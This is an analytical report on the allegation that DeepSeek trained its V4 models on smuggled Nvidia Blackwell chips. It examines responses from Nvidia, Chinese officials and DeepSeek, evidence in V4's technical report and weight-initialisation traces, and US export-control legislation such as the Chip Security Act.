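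The silences are compatible with very different facts. DeepSeek might ignore a true accusation or a false one. The Commerce Department might have been investigating the matter or known nothing about what the official was going to say. Nvidia could have declined to comment whether or not it had any idea where the chips were.

### Nvidia in the days after the report

In December, Nvidia had responded to a similar story by calling the alleged smuggling method "far-fetched" and promising to pursue any tip about smuggling. In February it said nothing on the record, although the accusation now came from a US official. It did not indicate whether it regarded the official's claim as a tip.

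It declined to comment again on 25 February, this time mainly about two sources' claim to Reuters that DeepSeek was not letting Nvidia or its American rival AMD see V4 before the release, and had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks. Developers normally share a major model with the leading chipmakers in advance so that it runs well on their hardware. Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek had departed from this practice, but Ben Bajarin, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government effort to disadvantage American hardware.

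The head start does not help establish which chips DeepSeek trained on. It concerned running the finished model, and a company can train a model on one kind of chip and then adapt it to run on another. DeepSeek would have had reason to work closely with Huawei whether it had trained V4 on Huawei chips or only planned to say it had.

Nvidia reported its quarterly results on the same day. The transcript of NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) does not mention DeepSeek, smuggling or diversion. Twelve analysts asked questions, on subjects from profit margins to data centres in space, but none raised the allegation.

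In her prepared remarks, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for customers based in China, but that Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether Beijing would let any in. The company's forecast of $78 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumed no sales of data centre computing products to China. Kress also warned that Chinese competitors were making progress, and argued that America should be the preferred supplier for every commercial business, "including those in China". Nvidia had made the same argument in January, and the Blackwell allegation had not visibly changed it.

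Kress also said customers were running nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell infrastructure, which helps put the alleged cluster in proportion. Assuming about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 5,000 Blackwells would need about ten megawatts, or roughly 0.1% of that total. A diversion of this size would be far too small to notice in Nvidia's sales figures.

### McGuire and Khan

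Reuters quoted reactions from two outsiders, McGuire and Saif Khan, who both opposed selling advanced chips to China. Khan had worked with McGuire on Biden's National Security Council, where he was director of technology and national security. The article summarized David Sacks and Jensen Huang's case for sales but quoted no supporter of sales responding to the news.

McGuire told Reuters that the report showed "why exporting any AI chips to China is so dangerous", because companies that were "brazenly violating" US controls would not obey a ban on military use. Khan argued that reliance on smuggled Blackwells underscored China's "massive shortfall" of domestic AI chips, so H200 approvals would be "a lifeline".

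Both men went further than the official, who had accused only DeepSeek and would not say how it got the chips. They spoke of Chinese "companies", and Khan called the chips "smuggled". In February, McGuire was generalizing from an unproven claim about one company. His generalization later gained some support when Unemployment Labs also found Blackwell traces in models from three other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

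Khan's argument depends less on whether the allegation was true, since McGuire's production estimates for Huawei already pointed to a severe shortage.

Inspections of Chinese data centres, if Beijing ever allowed them, could in principle address part of McGuire's concern by catching buyers who broke the rules. They would not address Khan's, because even law-abiding buyers of H200s would ease the shortage.

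## What the Chinese embassy and foreign ministry said

Chinese officials responded to the Blackwell allegation twice within about a day. The Chinese embassy in Washington sent Reuters a statement about US policy, and Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, told reporters in Beijing that she was not familiar with the matter. Neither the embassy nor Mao confirmed or denied that DeepSeek had the chips. Chinese officials had given similar replies to questions about American technology policy since at least 2024, so it is hard to tell how closely they considered this case.

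### The embassy's four objections

Reuters quoted the embassy listing four practices that Beijing opposes. Each phrase is recognizably aimed at part of US policy, though the quotation does not name the United States, DeepSeek or Nvidia.

"Drawing ideological lines" is a complaint that Washington decides which countries may have a technology based on their political systems. The state-run Global Times reported that Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, used almost the same words in February 2025, after US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens. The US Commerce Department drew such a line that May. According to The Star's *China slams US 'bullying' over new chip warnings*, it wanted to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from "our adversaries". The Blackwell control also fits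 the complaint because it applies to China as a whole.

When Beijing accuses Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", it is challenging the main justification for the chip controls, that advanced chips could help China's military. Beijing argues that Washington applies this reasoning to ordinary commercial products. Blackwell chips have both civilian and military uses, so the two governments could agree on the facts about DeepSeek and still disagree about whether the controls were justified.

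The embassy also opposed the "expansive use of export controls", which could refer to the reach of US rules into other countries or to the Entity List. The word "expansive" makes this an objection to how far Washington goes, not to export controls themselves, which China also uses. On 24 February Mao defended new Chinese controls on 20 Japanese organizations, with 20 more on a watch list, as "completely legitimate, justified and lawful" and said they safeguarded China's national security.

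The last objection, to "politicizing economic, trade, and technological issues", is the broadest and comes closest to disputing the allegation. Even if the embassy meant that the official had accused DeepSeek for political reasons, it did not call the claim false, because a politically motivated accusation can still be true.

The embassy's statement is not evidence for or against any part of the allegation, because the embassy could have sent it whether DeepSeek had several thousand smuggled Blackwells or none. Reuters may have quoted only part of the statement, but it is unlikely to have left out a denial.

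Some coverage nevertheless implied that China had denied the claim. MEXC's *U.S. officials target DeepSeek for training new AI model on restricted Nvidia* (2026), a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, stated that the embassy "rejected the accusation". Its next sentence quoted the embassy's four objections, but none of them denied anything the official had said. Reuters and the early version of its story in the Deccan Herald had used the more accurate verb "opposes".

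### The briefing of 24 February

A Reuters reporter also raised the allegation at the foreign ministry's regular briefing in Beijing. The ministry published the exchange in English in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*. The reporter summarized the official's claims about Blackwell training and the removal of technical indicators, then asked whether they were accurate and whether Chinese firms could use Blackwells without violating US export controls.

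Mao answered both questions by saying "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned" and that China had repeatedly made clear its "principled position" on US chip exports to China. She did not describe that position, but the embassy's statement that week gave a fuller account of it.

When asked about lawful use, Mao could easily have defended DeepSeek without discussing its hardware by pointing out that Chinese companies could at the time rent American chips through cloud services abroad. This would not have answered the official's claim that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, but the reporter's question, as the ministry transcribed it, did not mention the location.

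Mao may not have known about the story herself, since it was less than a day old, but the ministry as a whole did, because its embassy had already replied to Reuters. Spokespeople also say they are "not familiar" with a matter when that is hard to believe. A year earlier, Bloomberg had asked Guo about a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was compiling a list of American technology companies to target with antitrust investigations. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025*, he too said he was "not familiar" with the matter, although the question was about his own government's plans. He then said that China opposed overstretching national security and politicizing trade.

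At the February 2026 briefing, AFP also asked Mao about Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had illegally extracted capabilities from its Claude chatbot. Mao replied, "I'm not familiar with that", and this time added nothing about policy. The policy line may have been a stock answer to questions about chips, which would explain why Mao left it out when asked about distillation.

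### Earlier and later uses of the formula

The embassy's sentence combined phrases that Chinese officials had already used separately or in smaller groups. On 28 November 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1, a reporter asked the commerce ministry about expected US restrictions on as many as 200 Chinese chip companies. Its spokesman, He Yadong, replied that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and "abusing export control measures", according to the ministry's transcript (MOFCOM 2024).

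Officials began applying the formula to DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, and not only in disputes with Washington. When some South Korean government departments blocked access to DeepSeek, Guo objected to overstretching national security, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson* (2025). Four days later, the state-owned China Daily asked him about the attention that DeepSeek's free model was attracting. The question didn't accuse the company of anything, but Guo's answer included three of the four objections that the embassy would send to Reuters a year later.

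*China vows to safeguard companies amid potential DeepSeek ban* (Mo, 2025) reported that Mao used two of them in March 2025 when discussing a possible ban on DeepSeek on US government devices. She repeated them the following week, after Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had told its staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices (CGTN, *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek*).

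China's objections to export controls usually came from the commerce ministry, often in harsher language. In May 2025 the US government warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls. The ministry accused Washington of "abusing export controls to suppress and contain China" and warned that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law. The embassy's phrase "expansive use" was much milder and came with no threat.

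The table lists which of the four objections Chinese officials used, as the ministry's transcripts and news reports give their words.

| Date | Subject | Ideological lines | National security | Export controls | Politicizing trade and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Feb 2025 | South Korean departments block DeepSeek | | Yes | | |
| 10 Feb 2025 | Attention to DeepSeek's free model | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
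| 12 Feb 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| 10 March 2025 | Possible US device ban on DeepSeek | | Yes | | Yes |
| 21 May 2025 | US warning about Huawei chips | | | Yes | |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Blackwell allegation (embassy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 17 June 2026 | Report that the US had held off listing DeepSeek | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 Oct 2026 | US order to agencies to stop using DeepSeek | | Yes | | Yes |
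| 4 Dec 2026 | Jensen Huang's testimony on smuggling | Yes | | | Yes |

Liu Pengyu's January 2026 embassy statement on Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek is part of the same series, as is a June reply by Lin Jian, a third foreign ministry spokesman. Reuters had reported that Washington was holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but Lin still objected to the "abusing" of such lists, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100* (2026).

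Chinese officials often promised to defend Chinese companies. In March 2025 Mao said China would "firmly safeguard" their rights and interests, and she made a similar promise in October 2026, when the US government ordered its agencies to stop using DeepSeek's tools (Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026)). Neither she nor the embassy made that promise in their quoted responses to the Blackwell allegation in February, possibly because the US government had not yet acted against DeepSeek. Promising to defend the company might also have looked like a comment on whether it had broken the rules.

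### From "not familiar" to "groundless" on distillation

Beijing's position soon changed from the brief answer Mao gave AFP about Anthropic's complaint. By April, the US government had joined American companies in alleging distillation. The White House had done so publicly, and a State Department cable dated 24 April told US diplomats to raise concerns with foreign governments about Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, extracting and distilling American models.

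The Chinese embassy called claims that Chinese organizations were stealing American AI intellectual property "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress" in a statement to Reuters carried by The Express Tribune (2026). It also said that China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to The Vibes' *US escalates global campaign over alleged Chinese AI intellectual property breaches* (2026).

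After senior US officials called for investigations and raised the possibility of sanctions, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on 27 July that these actions "lack factual and legal grounds", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). To support this, the spokesperson argued that Chinese companies had released models at nearly the same time as American companies, and that some Chinese models had already reached leading levels of capability.

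The timing argument has some force, because a developer needs time to collect another model's answers and train on them. But the developer can distil an earlier American model, or add the answers late in training. Strong performance does not rule out distillation either, since developers can combine distillation with their own research.

The ministry's other arguments were about whether distillation was wrong. The spokesperson said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, that large multinationals regarded the technique as common in the industry, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. If correct, these points make sanctions harder to justify, but they do not show that DeepSeek did not distil American models, and they would be an unusual defence of a company that had never used the technique.

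In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies and the American models that each had allegedly targeted. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and politically motivated, according to Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026). Mao told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that she did not address the allegations about individual companies or the agencies' technical account of how the companies had disguised their requests.

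Mao also attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". She was answering a question about distillation, and the reports of her remarks do not mention chips. If she meant hardware as well as research, her claim would be hard to reconcile with a leading Chinese model trained on smuggled Nvidia chips.

Beijing had reasons to deny distillation but not the use of Blackwells. Washington called distillation theft, which China also condemns, and threatened sanctions over it. The Blackwell allegation was about breaking American export rules that China considers illegitimate, and denying it might have implied that Chinese companies ought to obey them. A denial about chips would also have been easier to disprove, because an inspector, a shipping record or a former employee could reveal their presence, while it is much harder to prove what a company did with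 another model's answers.

### Questions about smuggling in November and December 2026

No Chinese official seems to have commented publicly on the Blackwell allegation itself after 24 February 2026. Journalists gave the foreign ministry several chances to address chip smuggling in November and December, when Nvidia's controls came under scrutiny in the United States.

On 9 November AFP asked Guo about a Reuters report that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, and that Chinese authorities were approving them. He said China's position on US chips was consistent and suggested asking the responsible authorities. AFP also asked about US officials' claim that a woman linked to Jensen Huang had worked for Chinese intelligence. Guo called talk of a Chinese spy groundless and a smear. When a journalist asked whether he was denying that the woman worked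 for Chinese intelligence, he repeated the statement, according to 孟 (2026) in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*. *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, covered only the answer about spying.

Three days later, Mao said she was not aware of reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had acquired several H200s despite US controls. She also criticized Washington for overstretching the concept of national security and keeping "discriminatory lists" (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). When a reporter asked on 17 November about a US investigation into a Singapore company suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, Guo replied only that China's position was consistent (王 and 朱, *外交部回应美国政府调查涉英伟达芯片一事*, 2026).

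The ministry kept this position even after Huang acknowledged smuggling. Lawmakers said he had admitted in a closed hearing that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. When AFP asked Mao about this on 3 December, she said she did not know the details and that China's position was consistent (政知见's *美议员称黄仁勋在听证会上承认，英伟达有一些芯片被转移到中国* (2026)). Later that day, Huang publicly told a Senate committee in Washington that he believed smuggling was taking place. When asked about this testimony on 4 December, Guo opposed drawing ideological lines and turning economic, trade and technology issues into political and security ones (Antara's *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* (2026)).

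Guo made a sharper remark at that briefing, condemning a "technological iron curtain", and it received more attention. He was answering a question about a UN General Assembly resolution on the peaceful use of technology, as Sputnik's *中国外交部：滥用出口管制、构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026) shows. Dunya News' *Beijing warns against tech 'iron curtain' of export controls* (2026), an AFP report, quoted the remark and noted that Guo had spoken hours after Huang testified, so readers could easily mistake it for Beijing's response to the testimony.

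### A standing objection or an evasion

The embassy's statement may have been simply the standard objection to US technology policy, which officials use in almost any case. They had used parts of it to answer a foreign government's ban, a friendly question about DeepSeek's success and a news story about Beijing's own plans. In November, Guo gave the same reply about chips that China was reportedly approving and chips that a company had allegedly transferred illegally. Because officials used the same answers in such different cases, the answers provide almost no information about any of them.

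The other explanation is that Beijing deliberately avoided addressing the facts. Its spokespeople do deny factual claims when they want to. On 25 February, the day after saying she was not familiar with the Blackwell story, Mao called a US accusation of secret nuclear tests "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*). Nuclear testing is at least as sensitive as a private company's data centre, so sensitivity alone does not explain why she did not deny the claim about DeepSeek. In November, Guo denied the spying claim but declined to discuss chips at the same briefing.

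Both explanations are probably correct. A stock objection is useful to a spokesperson because it allows a response that neither confirms nor denies the allegation. But avoiding the question does not amount to admitting the charge. The foreign ministry may not have known what hardware DeepSeek owned, and would have risked embarrassment by vouching for the company. Beijing was also encouraging companies to use Chinese chips, and had little to gain from a public discussion of how much DeepSeek depended on Nvidia.

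Mao's answer on 24 February is very weak evidence that the allegation was true, because she gave almost the same reply about distillation, an allegation Beijing was denying two months later. Beijing had still not denied the Blackwell claim by December, which is slightly stronger evidence because it may suggest that officials were not confident the claim was false. But Beijing had more reason to answer the distillation charge, which Washington had pressed through a diplomatic cable and threats of sanctions. A denial about the chips would not have settled the matter, since a government accused of secret nuclear tests would probably deny them whether or not it had carried them out.

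## What DeepSeek said and what it disclosed about its hardware

DeepSeek said even less publicly than Beijing did. It did not respond to reporters about the allegations of December and 23 February, or to Reuters on 25 February about its new model, V4. In May it would not confirm whether a better supply of Huawei chips had allowed it to cut its prices, according to a Reuters report relayed by Digital Pakistan.

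No first-hand source supports the claim on some websites that DeepSeek denied using Blackwell chips. Bloomberg and Reuters both asked the company about the chips, and neither reported a denial. The claim may have come from confusion with Nvidia's reply in December, which one trade site presented as Nvidia saying that DeepSeek was not using Nvidia's chips.

### Why Huawei got V4 early

DeepSeek gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. Chipmakers use this access to make sure that a model runs efficiently on their hardware, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Their engineers write kernels, small programs that each perform one type of calculation on one type of chip. They also work out how to divide the model among many chips and check that it still gives the right answers.

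A chipmaker receives mostly a file of numbers, which work on any chip with suitable software, so the head start is weak evidence of which chips trained V4.

Ben Bajarin, the analyst who saw a government strategy behind the decision, expected little harm to Nvidia and AMD. He told Reuters that most businesses do not run DeepSeek's models and that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to adapt software to a chip "from months to weeks".

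The Chinese chipmakers used their head start to get V4 running on their chips by the day it came out. According to the market research firm TrendForce, Huawei's Ascend A2, A3 and 950 lines could all run it, as could chips from Cambricon, another Chinese company. Previously only Nvidia had supported a new model on its release day, and its rivals had usually taken months longer. Huawei also published sample code for fine-tuning V4, or training the finished model a little further. That shows some training of V4 is possible on Ascend chips, but not that DeepSeek did the original training on them.

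### What DeepSeek published with V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek V4*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the date as 23 April, probably because of the time difference. The official version of the larger model, V4-Pro, followed on 13 August, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026). Anyone can download V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash.

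In February, the US official predicted that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained the model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek made no such claim in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and did not name any training chip in the main text.

In a footnote to its release announcement, translated by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek wrote that a shortage of "high-end compute" was limiting how many requests V4-Pro could serve, and that it expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year. The footnote concerned the chips used to run the model for customers, rather than to train it. DeepSeek cut prices in May, earlier than it had forecast, then raised them sharply in August.

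Others have claimed on DeepSeek's behalf that it trained V4 on Huawei chips. LabIndex, a website that catalogues AI models, says V4 was trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend 950PR and does not depend on Nvidia or its CUDA programming platform "anywhere in the stack". DeepSeek's own report contradicts this, because one of the kernels the company published with V4 is written for CUDA. The timing also makes the claim implausible, because DeepSeek had already finished training the V4 preview by April, when it was still waiting for Ascend 950 systems to arrive in volume.

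At V4's launch, Huawei promised "full support" for the model on its Ascend processors, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that outsiders did not know how V4's training had been split between Huawei and Nvidia chips, though Huawei acknowledged that its processors had played a role.

DeepSeek had been much more open about V3 in December 2024.

| Detail | V3 report | V4 report, main text |
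|---|---|---|
| Training chip | Nvidia H800 | Not named |
| Number of chips | 2,048 | Not given |
| GPU hours | 2.788 million | Not given |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 13 billion (Flash), 49 billion (Pro) |
| Training text, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion (Flash), 33 trillion (Pro) |
| Main number format in training | FP8 | FP8, with FP4 added in the last stage |

(Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads.)

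The hardware details in the V3 report were good publicity for DeepSeek's efficiency, and the company had bought its H800s when they were legal. DeepSeek might have left the same details out of the V4 report to hide the use of banned chips, but it might also have left them out if it had trained on legal Nvidia chips, since Beijing was pressing Chinese firms to buy domestic ones.

### Which details could identify a chip

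Of the details DeepSeek omitted about V4, GPU hours would have been the most useful, because they would have allowed an estimate of how fast its chips were. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Dividing that by V3's GPU hours gives roughly 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is a believable rate for an H800. A result two or three times higher for V4 would have suggested a newer generation of chip.

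By the same rule, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. At V3's rate, that is about 8.2 million H800 hours, or five and a half months on the 2,048-chip cluster DeepSeek already had. This estimate leaves out failed runs and later refinement, but it suggests that DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro without any Blackwell chips, so the model's size alone does not settle whether DeepSeek used them.

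Number formats attracted more attention. A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter formats save memory and time but lose some accuracy. Hopper chips can do arithmetic in an 8-bit format, FP8, and Blackwell chips added a 4-bit format, FP4. Since V4 uses FP4, some observers assumed that DeepSeek had Blackwells. The Register, a technology news site, disputed that inference, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

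The technical report largely supports The Register. DeepSeek introduced FP4 only in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Even then, its software rounded most of the affected numbers to FP4 and converted them back to FP8 before calculating with them. Converting back loses nothing because FP8 covers a wider range of values. It also let DeepSeek reuse its existing FP8 training software unchanged. Hopper chips can do all of this. DeepSeek noted that mixing FP4 with FP8 was no faster than using FP8 alone on existing hardware, so the main benefit was lower memory use.

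One passage is harder to reconcile with the use of Hopper chips. DeepSeek wrote that a component which selects the relevant parts of a long text does its multiplication "entirely in FP4", and that this makes it faster. Such a gain would make most sense on a chip with FP4 circuits, such as a Blackwell or an Ascend 950. But DeepSeek said the purpose was to speed up the model in use, so the passage is at most weak evidence of which chips DeepSeek expected to run it on.

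Other details, such as the published CUDA kernel, point to Nvidia chips but are consistent with both Hopper and Blackwell. Another kernel, which generates text, uses "distributed shared memory", which Nvidia introduced with Hopper and kept in Blackwell. DeepSeek also described a way to overlap calculation with communication so that a cluster can work with slower links between chips. This would have suited the H800, whose main handicap was its slow link, but it would also help on Huawei's hardware.

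DeepSeek tested that last technique on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and the main text mentions Huawei's hardware nowhere else. It reported speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times for cases such as "rollouts". In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, and DeepSeek's software scores them and adjusts the model accordingly. A rollout is the step in which the model writes the answers, which is inference even though it takes place during training. Ascend chips could therefore have run rollouts for V4's training while Nvidia chips did the rest, which would be consistent with Huawei's statement about a role. According to 4o4-ai, The Register interpreted the test similarly.

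ChinaTalk also concluded that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though it said "probably" in one place and stated it as fact in another. It assumed that the chips were Hoppers and that DeepSeek had fallen behind because it lacked better ones. It drew partly on the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, whose sources blamed V4's delay on moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend chips and described a serious training failure in mid-2025. The sources did not say which chips DeepSeek used in the end.

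### The trace in the model's numbers

The best evidence on that question is Will DePue's November 2026 analysis of the traces that starting values leave in a finished model. DePue is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs.

A formula generates the random-looking starting values from a single number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A GPU speeds this up by dividing the work among many parallel threads. The number of threads can depend on the chip's number of processor cores, so chips with different core counts can put the same values in different places. The surviving traces can therefore indicate the core count.

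DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for the ones that best matched each model. V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, the count for Nvidia's B200 and B300. V4-Pro matched one with 152 cores, the count for the GB200 and GB300. All four are Blackwell chips. V3 matched Hopper, as expected, since DeepSeek had said it used H800s, which are Hopper chips.

With so many combinations, some will match by luck. DePue measured the matches in sigma, a unit for how far a result stands above random variation, and calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models he identified as Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385, too high for luck to be a serious explanation. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right about all of them.

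A mistaken interpretation is more plausible. Owen (2026) pointed out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the whole finding depends on one inferred number, the thread count. Any other hardware that produced the same count would leave the same trace. The only alternative Unemployment Labs found was a specially configured AMD chip, which US rules also keep out of China. DePue ruled out that chip for V4-Flash and considered it very unlikely for V4-Pro. The evidence is also stronger for V4-Flash, the smaller model, because his test on a physical chip covered only that model.

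The trace also dates from when a model's starting numbers were created. DeepSeek could in principle have created them on a Blackwell and trained the model on other chips, or switched chips partway through training. DePue acknowledged this but still described the models as "Blackwell-trained", which is probably right. The program that creates the starting numbers normally goes on to train the model on the same machines, and a developer with only a few Blackwells would have little reason to start a large run on them.

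DePue estimated that if DeepSeek used Blackwells, training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 of them for two to three months, and training V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 for six to eight weeks. These estimates are rough, with a full range of 750 to 6,000 chips for V4-Pro, but they are close to the "several thousand" that The Information's sources had described a year earlier. The same method gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which was actually trained on 2,048.

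None of this shows where the chips were, because a model's numbers are the same whether the chips are in Inner Mongolia or in a rented data centre abroad. The V4-Pro result fits the smuggling explanation less well than the V4-Flash result. Nvidia sells the B200 and B300 mainly in the eight-chip servers that smugglers reportedly preferred, and the GB200 and GB300 mainly in 72-chip systems. DeepSeek may have smuggled both kinds, or it may have used a data centre abroad for the larger model.

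## What the Commerce Department and Congress said and did, February to September 2026

The Commerce Department had not answered Reuters' questions about DeepSeek. The next day, 24 February, its assistant secretary for export enforcement, David Peters, testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee about how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was enforcing export controls.

### Huizenga and the word "smuggled"

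Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who chairs the subcommittee, began by telling members that Reuters had just reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on "illegally smuggled" Blackwell chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). Reuters had not reported that the chips were smuggled. The official it cited declined to say how DeepSeek got them, and Reuters wrote only that the training "could represent a violation" of US export controls.

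Huizenga credited Reuters with a claim that its source had refused to make. He may have merged the Reuters story with one from The Information, whose sources had described a smuggling route in December. Smuggling is the most likely explanation if the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

Huizenga presented the case as one of several thefts of American technology. He accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of stealing from American laboratories through distillation. He also said that Huawei smuggled enough components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2024 to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its best AI chips, and that Washington found out only because a technology blog told BIS. If he is right, the US government missed a diversion hundreds of times larger than the one alleged in the DeepSeek case.

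### The Chip Security Act

Huizenga's remedy was the Chip Security Act, which he introduced in May 2025. He told the hearing that with the bill, DeepSeek could "never again use the black market" to get chips. The bill's original text (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the advanced chips it covers. Exporters would have to add the verification mechanism before a chip left the country, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

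The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a later replacement text proposed in July 2025, gave the department more choice. It listed three acceptable methods, each with a different weakness, and let the secretary approve others.

| Method | How it would work | How a smuggler might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | Inspectors periodically count the chips at the approved destination | Leave convincing fakes in place of the real servers |
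| Certification | A US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips certifies that it can account for them all | Deceive or corrupt the company's staff |
| Ping-based checks | The chip exchanges timed signals with a trusted server, as with Nvidia's own location software | Take the chip offline, which hides its location but may raise an alarm |

According to The Information, smugglers dismantled servers after the manufacturers had inspected them. Repeated checks of any kind could have disrupted this route, which a single inspection would have missed.

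Huizenga's promise about DeepSeek was still too strong. A rule on future exports would not cover Blackwells already abroad, and the Commerce Department could choose audits, which are the easiest of the three to fool. Location checks would also not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips would be where the exporter said they were.

The bill has had wide support from both parties. Legis1 counted 17 Republican and 13 Democratic backers, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0. The main opposition came from industry. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

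Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account is easy to believe because Nvidia demonstrated its own location software in December 2025.

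By July 2026 senators planned to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress reliably passes each year. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco), a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, listed two companion bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip sales, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called the move a new escalation in the US-China rivalry.

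On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and expected to release the full text within days. The AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, turning the administration's current policy into a law that the president could not reverse on his own.

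### What Peters confirmed

Peters, whose office would investigate the DeepSeek allegation, testified less than a day after it appeared. When a member asked whether chip smuggling was happening, he answered, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on", according to New Kerala's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. He called preventing diversion his office's "bread and butter task".

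This confirmed that smuggling was a continuing problem, but not that DeepSeek had any smuggled chips. Peters's written testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), named neither DeepSeek nor Blackwell, which is unsurprising if he submitted it before Reuters published its story. The IANS report on the questioning contains no answer from him about DeepSeek either. IANS may have omitted a remark, but a senior official confirming the Blackwell allegation by name would have been the main news of the hearing.

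Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how many H200s the government had approved for sale to China, according to Bloomberg. Peters replied that Nvidia had not yet sold any there. This did not answer her question, because a company can hold a licence for months before it ships anything.

He spent most of his testimony arguing for more money and heavier fines. In the 2025 fiscal year, his office had a budget of $87 million and brought in about $278 million: $192 million in penalties, $81 million in forfeited assets and $5 million in restitution. IANS compared the $278 million with funding of $191 million, but the $191 million was probably the whole bureau's budget.

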